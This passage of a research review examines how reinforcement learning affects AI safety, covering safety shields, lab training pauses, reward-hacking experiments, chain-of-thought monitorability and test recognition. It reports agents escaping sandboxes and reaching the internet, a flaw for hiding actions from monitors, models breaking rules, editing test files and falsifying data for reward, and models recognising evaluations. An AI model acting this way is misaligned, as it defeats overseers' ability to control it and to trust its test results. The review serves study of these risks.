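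Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned three models on verified plans and then applied RL. They tested each model on 200 prompts:

| Model | Stage | Success | Impossible action | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | SFT | 59.0% | 36.5% | 0.5% |
| | SFT, then RL | 70.5% | 25.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-8B | SFT | 62.0% | 30.5% | 1.0% |
| | SFT, then RL | 74.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT | 67.0% | 30.5% | 0.0% |
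| | SFT, then RL | 76.0% | 22.0% | 0.0% |

RL raised success rates by 9 to 12 percentage points. All three trained models did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol (26.5%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (31.0%), which Xu and colleagues prompted but did not train. The RL stage used 500 additional planning problems, so some of the gain may come from the extra training data.

Almost all of the improvement came from a drop in impossible actions. Few plans broke a safety rule even before RL, apparently because the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning were well chosen. When the smallest model learned from plans made without any safety rule, 80% of its plans that reached the goal broke one, compared with 0.8% when it learned only from problems where the rule forced a change of plan.

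Even with fixed reward ranges, training can reinforce a plan that breaks the rules, because it compares four plans for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. If three plans contain impossible actions and earn −0.8 each, a rule-breaking plan that earns −0.43 is above average and becomes more likely. This would matter most early in training, when good plans are rare, and the preceding fine-tuning reduces the problem.

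The strongest protection is to run the verifier again when the robot is in use. Xu and colleagues did this in a separate test, sending rejected plans back to the model for up to three rounds of correction. With these corrections, Llama-8B produced an acceptable plan for 77.5% of prompts after RL, compared with 68% after fine-tuning alone. The robot never executes a plan that the verifier rejects, so RL only has to make rejections less frequent.

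That protection covers only what someone wrote into the symbolic description. In 30 trials with a real robot arm stacking blocks, the verifier accepted 19 plans from the RL-trained model, but the arm completed only 14. In the other five, the arm placed a block inaccurately or could not reach high enough, and neither problem broke a written rule.

### Shields and runtime assurance

A shield applies the same principle to individual actions. It is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified component monitors a complicated, unverified one and takes over when necessary. Engineers only have to prove properties of the shield, so they can use a network trained by RL without verifying it.

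As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, the calculation begins with a model of the environment and a set of states that must never occur, such as collisions. A program marks these states as dangerous. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked one, whatever the system does, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states are safe. Each has at least one action that leads to another safe state, and the shield permits only such actions.

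Some shields give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while others let it choose freely and replace dangerous choices. Replacement is easier to add to an existing system, but it can disrupt learning because the reward then follows an action the policy did not choose. The trainer should credit the reward to the action the shield carried out.

Take the car that was approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s² and take half a second to respond. The distance it needs is

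$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a} \;=\; 20\times0.5+\frac{20^2}{2\times5} \;=\; 50\text{ metres},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay and $a$ the braking. At 48 metres, a shield would certainly override an order to accelerate, but it would already be too late, and the car would hit the lorry at about 4.5 m/s. If the shield checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. The shield must therefore start braking at the last check before the gap falls below 50 metres.

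The shield's guarantee depends on those figures. If worn brakes slow the car by only 4 m/s², it needs 60 metres to stop. A shield that still assumes 5 m/s² and brakes at 50 metres will let the car hit the lorry at about 9 m/s. An RL policy trained with worn brakes might slow down earlier and avoid the crash, and the shield would allow this. But nobody has verified the policy, so the guarantee cannot depend on it.

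Shields can help a policy learn faster as well as protect it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulation in which a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone flew nearby. The shield was designed on the assumption that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never crashed, even during training, and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one took. But a policy trained with a shield may not learn to avoid collisions by itself, so engineers should not remove the shield after training.

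When no action is completely safe, engineers can set a limit on risk. A probabilistic shield permits an action if the chance of disaster within a fixed number of steps stays below the limit, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. In a second simulation, wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone. A shield that allowed no risk over 20 steps sent the drone on a long detour, while shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it fly between two buildings. With these looser shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

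These limits don't cap the total risk of a journey. Suppose a shortcut carries an 8% risk each time and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield permits the shortcut at every step, because the drone could still stay within the limit by flying carefully afterwards. If the drone takes the shortcut four times in a row, its total risk is about 28%.

Calculating the safe states is also hard for large systems, although current methods can handle models with billions of states. For an agent that browses the internet or writes software, nobody has a model for calculating these states. The closest equivalent is a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks actions such as connecting to outside networks. A sandbox can work even if nobody understands the agent, but only if the software around the agent behaves as its engineers believe.

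### What laboratories did in 2026

In 2026 that assumption failed at OpenAI more than once. During an evaluation in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited this incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company had paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and was still delaying its largest planned RL run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Anthropic also reported in August that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

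OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring. Its classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The delay matters because an agent that acted every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour.

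OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed RL 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of agents tried to break out of the company's research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses and that agents had no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

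In a separate pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

While training was still paused, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though the company called that an aspiration and doubted that such a case could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of the finished model.

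Several of the guidelines limit what RL can reinforce. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review training tasks for exploits, adjust graders to penalise cheating, and stop automated graders from seeing the chain of thought. They should also track how often models recognise tests, and set a level at which training may not proceed. Other guidelines cover how a run can be stopped. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers should each hold a veto, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

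On the same day, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes went beyond its task without asking. OpenAI hoped to keep the same base model and apply further RL to it, evidently thinking that different reward training could correct the faults. Someone who wants to limit RL would try this too, but someone who distrusts RL would advise against it.

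OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and thought frontier models could be trained responsibly only without live internet access. It had also let in four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions. He welcomed the arrangement but said it gave the assessors less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

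At the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed other limits, neither of which restricts RL as such. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) quotes a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later ones during the first 14 days after its training. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

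OpenAI would base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A limit on perplexity would restrain the capable predictors that Greenblatt worries about. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what RL had taught them to do, so OpenAI would need its other evaluations to distinguish them.

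## Evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes language models harder to check

Limits on RL are useful only if people can still tell what a reward-trained model is doing. RL could make this harder by teaching a model to earn its score in unintended ways, by making its written reasoning less informative, or by making it better at detecting when it is being tested. Researchers have measured all three effects in language models. But most of their studies compare a model before and after RL, or models that differ in many ways, so it is hard to separate the effect of RL from that of greater ability, a larger network or different training data.

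### Reward hacking

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) measured rule-breaking in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. In one set of tasks, the model completes jobs using its own computing resources and an external service, and its instructions limit the number of requests to that service. The software records extra requests but does not block them. The reward counts only the work done, so the model can get a higher reward by breaking the limit.

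Shen admits a task to the experiment only if a program has completed it within the rules, and has also found a way to break the rules that earns more than any permitted strategy. Let $V$ be the reward, $C$ the set of permitted runs, $U$ an upper limit on what they can earn, and $\tau_s$ a run that breaks the rules. Then

$$\max_{\tau\in C}V(\tau)\;\le\;U\;<\;V(\tau_s).$$

A violation counts as profitable only if it earns more than permitted runs can. The results for the request-limited tasks, with 48 attempts under each condition, were:

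| Measure | Before RL | RL rewarding work | RL with a penalty for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Task completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the limit (1 = all of it) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when extra requests are allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Profitable violations rose from 6 attempts to 34, far more than chance would explain. An evaluator who tested the model only where extra requests were allowed would have seen better work and no rule-breaking. Another set of tasks rewarded a reported test result. In those tasks, the reported score approached its maximum while the model repaired less of the software.

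Mixing the exploitable tasks with tasks that did not reward violations delayed profitable violations but did not prevent them. When a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, the rate of profitable violations on the request-limited tasks was 18.8%, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training on exploitable tasks alone. After 128 updates on the mixture, the rate reached 97.9%.

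The last column of the table comes from the same RL algorithm with a different reward, which subtracts 1 whenever a run breaks a rule. Profitable violations fell to zero in 48 attempts, although by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The penalty was less effective on a model that had already learned to break the rules. In these tasks, then, the harm came from a reward that left out a rule, and RL could also teach the model to obey that rule when software detected violations.

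Because Shen compares a model with an earlier version of itself, differences in size or pretraining cannot explain the change. But the experiment does not include a version trained on the same tasks without RL. As with the coding model discussed earlier, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring runs might have taught the same violations. Shen also leaves open whether larger models would change as much.

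Models that learn to cheat on some tasks can also misbehave on others. Shen cites a November 2025 study by Anthropic in which reward hacking generalised to broader misconduct. In one of Shen's own cases, a model trained on resource tasks later used prohibited test labels in an unrelated data-analysis benchmark, which its original version had not done. This single case is weak evidence, and supervised fine-tuning alone can also produce broad misconduct.

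Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. Some of the cheating exposed information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

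| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

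These figures show how much cheating hinders evaluation, but not how much of the cheating RL caused. METR had no version of the model trained without RL for comparison, and it notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects cheating rates. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was overt enough to detect, and partly credited OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought. It would be more worried by a later model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

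### What monitorability tests measure

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* predicted that rewarding final answers would make written reasoning less trustworthy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly argued that reasoning may become less readable as developers spend more computing power on reinforcement learning. Earlier language models were trained almost entirely on text that people had written or judged, but reasoning models rely heavily on outcome-based rewards, which may do nothing to keep their reasoning readable.

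Testing this prediction requires a measure of monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's relevant behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Several studies use tests that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2025. In some tests, researchers add a hint to a question, and a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps behind a correct answer or detect cheating. The usual score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the former and clears 90% of the latter scores 0.72.

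Hints create a difficulty, because the model might have given the same answer without one. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, work out how much this matters. Let $p_1$ be the rate of the suggested answer with the hint and $p_0$ the rate without it. At least a fraction

$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

of the suggested answers given with the hint must be due to it. If the monitor flags a fraction $m$ of all the suggested answers, its detection rate $r$ on those that the hint caused satisfies

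$$\max\!\left(0,\frac{m+R-1}{R}\right)\;\le\;r\;\le\;\min\!\left(1,\frac{m}{R}\right).$$

The upper bound assumes that as many flags as possible are on answers that the hint caused, and the lower bound assumes that as many as possible are on answers that it did not cause. Guan and colleagues' standard measure of sensitivity equals the upper bound.

This can distort a comparison between models of different ability. Suppose a weak model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time when a hint suggests it and 40% of the time without the hint. If the monitor flags 60% of the wrong answers given with the hint, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. RL then makes the model better at the subject, so it gives the wrong answer only 10% of the time without the hint, but still 80% of the time with it. If the monitor still flags 60% of those answers, its true detection rate is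 between 54% and 69%. The standard measure has fallen from 100% to 69%, even though the monitor flags the same share of answers and the true detection rate may have risen.

### Reasoning before and after RL

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, report that earlier studies, including Guan and colleagues', often found that monitorability improved early in RL but frequently plateaued or declined with longer training. They followed two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, through 800 steps of RL that rewarded only correct answers and correct format. In most of their tests, monitorability rose quickly and then levelled off or fell slightly.

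The training data made a large difference. On a subset of the tests, averaged over both models, training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following raised the score by up to 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 afterwards. Training on mathematics alone raised it by 0.11 and then lowered it by 0.04. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone made it much less monitorable on code. The early gains are somewhat overstated because Xiong and colleagues used the best result from the first 300 steps, which favours lucky measurements.

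These results count against the claim that rewarding answers always damages written reasoning. They also cast doubt on ability as the main explanation for changes in monitorability, because performance and monitorability sometimes moved in opposite directions. But a higher monitorability score did not mean that the answer depended more on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, so a model might mention a hint more often without relying more on its written reasoning.

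RL had already influenced both models before the study began. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, an RL-trained model. The study therefore measures the effect of further RL on models that already reason at length. It also covers only small models and a few hundred training steps, so it provides little evidence about RL at the scale that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns about.

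*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) makes a rare comparison between RL and other kinds of training by measuring how well the original model predicts the reasoning text of its trained versions. Text from the RL-trained version was about as predictable as the original model's own text, but text from versions trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation was much less predictable. One likely reason is that RL reinforces text the model already writes, whereas the other methods train it to copy text from elsewhere. RL therefore need not produce strange language, but an ordinary-looking explanation can still leave out the real reason for an answer.

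Another test is whether other models can use the reasoning. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) describes training the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with RL on a set of medical calculations. The model's accuracy rose from 11% to 18%. When five other models read its reasoning, the average agreement between their answers rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. A supervisor who took agreement among several monitors as a sign of correctness would have been misled.

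### Comparisons between finished models

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave two weaker models progressively longer parts of each piece and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker models less, with a correlation of −0.39. This could be a problem for oversight, since developers may have to use weak models to monitor strong ones.

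The pattern has large exceptions. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh in helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and helpfulness is only about −0.17, which is too weak to establish a trend with so few models.

The study also can't show that RL is responsible, because the models differ in size, data and developer. In one pair, the model trained with RL did better. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third for helpfulness, while a smaller model trained to imitate its answers ranked tenth. Size may explain that difference, but imitation did not guarantee helpful reasoning.

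The strongest evidence of a frontier model becoming harder to monitor comes from OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In tests where nobody asked the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. A monitor that read both reasoning and actions also generally did worse, but one that read only actions did better. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that often leaves out evidence the monitor needs. The gap mostly closed when the two models wrote equally long reasoning, but it remained in two sets of tests.

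Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold, so a supervisor may have less reasoning to read.

OpenAI tests how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters, because a model that can control its reasoning could also make it less trustworthy. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. This ability increased markedly during RL training, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it.

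This still does not show that RL was the cause. The ability to control reasoning rose together with the ability to work without it, so growing capability may explain both. The network's design is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. The 60-layer network in the earlier example needed at least 17 written tokens for 1,000 dependent steps. If it ran through its layers four times per token, it would need at least five. According to Fortune, several of these experts worried mainly about the precedent for later models and did not claim that the design necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI is quite confident that the design does not explain the change in control over reasoning, but that statement does not cover the shortening of the reasoning,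 which caused most of the fall in monitorability.

### Training a model to be monitorable

Researchers can also use RL to make reasoning easier to monitor. Fu and colleagues trained separate copies of each of their starting models by supervised fine-tuning, by RL with rewards from models that judged the reasoning and answers, and by on-policy distillation. All three methods generally improved monitorability. Because the copies share a starting point, comparing them gives better evidence about the training methods than comparing finished products does. The results show that RL does not necessarily make reasoning less informative.

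It does not show what happens when a developer rewards only results, because all three methods aimed to improve monitoring. The measurements also conflicted in places. For one model trained by on-policy distillation, the score based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points on one set of tests, while the score based on the lower bound fell by 6.22. An evaluator using only the standard measure would have seen a clear improvement.

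In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took three models whose reasoning had lost its connection with their behaviour and rewarded them for a stronger statistical relationship between reasoning and output. This recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. They list compressing the reasoning, training against a monitor, and training on synthetic documents as possible causes of such losses. Training on synthetic documents need not involve RL, so avoiding RL would not remove every risk to readable reasoning.

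Both approaches train the reasoning itself, which carries the risk, noted earlier, that a model stops writing down whatever lowers its reward. Fu and colleagues tested their models with several monitors, which reduces the chance that the models had only learned to satisfy one monitor. But hints planted by a researcher are a mild test, and a model might disclose a hint's influence but still conceal serious misconduct.

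### Recognition of tests

OpenAI also looked for signs in Astra's reasoning that it suspected a test. In a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI found such signs in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rate in the original staff sessions, which involved several models, was 0.76%. Apollo Research found much higher rates in artificial situations designed to reveal deception or sabotage. With both models at the same reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. Astra's rate was 50.6% at its highest setting.

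If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them, then by the earlier formula its real failure rate can be about twice the measured rate. That error is manageable, but the danger is greater when the model recognises a test without writing that down. Shorter reasoning could hide such recognition, so lower monitorability also makes measurements of test recognition less reliable.

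Astra's frequent recognition of evaluations complicates the evidence that it behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged seriously objectionable actions in 34 of Astra's simulated runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. After OpenAI removed tasks in which either model wrote about being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer such flags. The improvement is therefore not explained by cases where the models wrote that they were being tested, but it might be explained by cases where they recognised a test without saying so. Some of the difference could also come from misconduct that the monitor missed. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not treat low rates of misconduct in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often recognised evaluations and Apollo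 had only a short time to test it.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation doesn't always behave well. In simulated cybersecurity exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, yet it attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. The Institute does not yet know how much Astra's suspicions affected its actions.

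RL plausibly encourages models to recognise tests, because a model that has practised on many graded tasks may have earned reward for working out what the grader wanted. OpenAI tracks reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring during training, and found that it increased slightly over the training of both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, though the increase varied by dataset. Once trained, Astra scored higher than its predecessor in some evaluations and lower in others. The increase during training is more relevant to RL than the comparison between finished models, but growing ability could also explain it, since a more capable model should be better at spotting an unrealistic test however its developers trained it.

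### A decisive comparison

To isolate the effect of RL, researchers would have to compare equally capable models trained with and without it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies RL and supervised fine-tuning to copies of the same partly trained network, and reports that RL preserved general abilities that supervised fine-tuning degraded. Researchers could use the same approach to measure how easy each copy is to check.

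An experiment on whether RL makes a language model harder to check would need at least three copies of the model, all trained on the same problems. One would learn by RL from the correctness of its answers. Another would learn from demonstrations written by people, or by a model that had no reward training. The third would imitate the original model's highest-scoring answers. If the third copy became as hard to check as the RL-trained one, the cause would be selection by score rather than the RL algorithm, and a rule that banned only RL would not prevent it.

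Making the copies equally capable is difficult. If the RL-trained copy solved 70% of the problems and the copy trained on demonstrations solved only 50%, researchers could use an earlier version of the RL-trained copy that also solved 50%, but Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that monitorability is often highest early in training. Alternatively, they could train a larger network on demonstrations until it solved 70%. Greenblatt expects developers to face that choice if they give up RL, but the larger network might need less written reasoning and so be harder to monitor. Both comparisons would tend to favour RL, so if the RL-trained model were still harder to check in both, greater ability would be an unlikely explanation. A finding that it was easier to check would be harder to interpret.

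Researchers should include tasks like Shen's, in which software can prove that a violation occurred, and report both of Fu and colleagues' bounds. They should compare reasoning at its natural length as well as at equal lengths, because if RL shortens reasoning, a comparison only at equal lengths would miss part of the harm. To measure whether a model recognises tests, they should vary how obvious a test is and see whether the model's behaviour changes, instead of relying on what it writes about being tested.

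The number of trials needed depends on how common the misconduct is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misconduct rates of 10% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 200 independent attempts per model. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, they need about 23,500. They also need to repeat each kind of training several times, because two models trained the same way can differ by chance. If they train only one model each way, adding test questions can't show whether the difference would happen again.

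## What is lost in performance without reinforcement learning

Developers use RL because it often makes models better at their tasks, so avoiding it can reduce performance. The loss is largest on tasks where a program can check answers but nobody has good demonstrations of how to reach them. It is smaller when a developer can gather better demonstrations, try many answers to each problem or copy a stronger model. As with monitorability, the fairest evidence comes from comparing versions of the same base model.

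### Counterexamples in mathematics

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to disprove false mathematical statements. Each statement was a true theorem with one condition removed. For example, every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is bounded. Without "closed", this is false, because 1/x is continuous between 0 and 1 but grows without limit near 0. A counterexample must meet all the remaining conditions and violate the conclusion, and a short program checks both.

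The team first fine-tuned the model on 1,000 worked counterexamples and then continued with RL, using two different rewards. One counts only whether the example violates the conclusion. The other also gives partial credit for each remaining condition that the example meets. In the main training run, the results on 201 false statements and 347 true theorems were:

| Test | Base model | SFT | SFT, then RL with partial credit | SFT, then RL without it |
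|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement disproved, one attempt | 30% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| False statement disproved in at least one of eight attempts | 49% | 64% | 68% | 67% |
| True theorem recognised, prompt as in training | 27% | 0% | 34% | 65% |
| True theorem recognised, direct true-or-false question | 36% | 21% | 73% | 84% |

Supervised training taught the model the form of a counterexample but not what makes one correct. The share of answers in the required format rose from 45% to 100%, but the small gain in correct answers could be due to chance. The share that met the remaining conditions but failed as counterexamples because they didn't violate the conclusion rose from 1% to 31%. The fine-tuned model even offered supposed counterexamples to true theorems. RL corrected much of this. It also raised the score on a separate test of school mathematics from 83% to 88%, while supervised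 training alone left it at 82%.

The table also contains a 31-point gap, from 34% to 65%, but this is between the two rewards, not between RL and supervised training. With partial credit, a wrong example that meets every remaining condition earns 0.35 and declining to give an example loses 0.20, so the model learns to always give one. Without partial credit, both responses earn 0. A true theorem has no counterexample, so a model that never declines will always get it wrong. The gap averaged 33 points over four training runs, but it was only 4 points when the model was asked directly whether the theorem was true.

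The comparison probably exaggerates how much performance is lost without RL. All the demonstrations were counterexamples, so the model never saw a case where it should accept a theorem, and Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that mixing in other data would remove the effect. RL didn't include any true theorems either, but it gave the model far more practice, with about 56,000 attempts at 3,506 problems over nine hours. The supervised stage took less than five minutes.

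Sampling more attempts could also make up much of the difference. With eight attempts, the fine-tuned model disproved 64% of the false statements, more than the RL-trained models did with one attempt and almost as many as they did with eight. A user who has the checking program could therefore skip RL and run more attempts instead.

### Demonstrations and rewards together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use demonstrations to supply what a reward leaves out. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the model's answers from the demonstrations. The reward is

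$$r(x,y)\;=\;\mathbf{1}[y\text{ passes the check}]\times D(x,y),$$

where $D(x,y)$ is the probability, according to the discriminator, that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is a demonstration. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks, and a correct one earns more if it resembles the demonstrations.

On a set of faulty programs, the method raised the model's repair rate from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as a human programmer's. RL with the check alone was also accurate but tended to rewrite the whole program. Supervised training produced small edits but did not reliably fix the fault. A demonstration shows the size of an edit directly but leaves the reason it works implicit.

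The method helped most where the model could cheat. In an arithmetic task, the model could edit the file that tested its answer, and a tenth of the demonstrations showed this being done. Models trained with ordinary RL cheated in more than 96% of attempts, even with a KL penalty, because a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one. Training with the combined reward cut cheating to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Models trained with supervised learning also rarely cheated, but their accuracy hardly improved. Since the combined method is itself a form of RL, these results are better evidence for adding demonstrations to RL than for giving up RL.

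### Contest problems and other tasks

At a much larger scale, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares three models built on the same base. V3 is an ordinary assistant that does not reason at length. R1-Zero came from RL alone, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. R1 came from alternating stages of supervised training and RL.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
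| Codeforces, contest programming (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

The gains from RL are large in contest mathematics and programming, where a program can score millions of attempts. They are small in general knowledge, which the base model had mostly learned already. R1-Zero was much worse than V3 at following instructions, which its reward did not measure apart from the format. The differences between V3 and R1 reflect everything DeepSeek did differently, so they only roughly indicate how much RL helped.

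### Whether RL adds new abilities

A model can improve on such tests by learning to solve new problems or by solving familiar ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

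$$\text{pass@}k \;=\; 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and that RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score with one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, where one correct attempt is enough, the average falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem.

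Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the larger base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. The base model would also have been fairly likely to write the RL-trained models' solutions.

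*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this view. It concludes that RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic checker provides the rewards, changed which answers the model gave but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors.

Others dispute that RL adds nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RL, while others that had been solvable stopped being so. By the rule of three, 256 failures only show that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% would look unsolvable in 60% of such tests, and repeating the test without further training would make it look solvable 40% of the time. However, the paper reports that restricting RL to the hardest problems raised the 256-attempt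 score above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which repeated testing would not explain.

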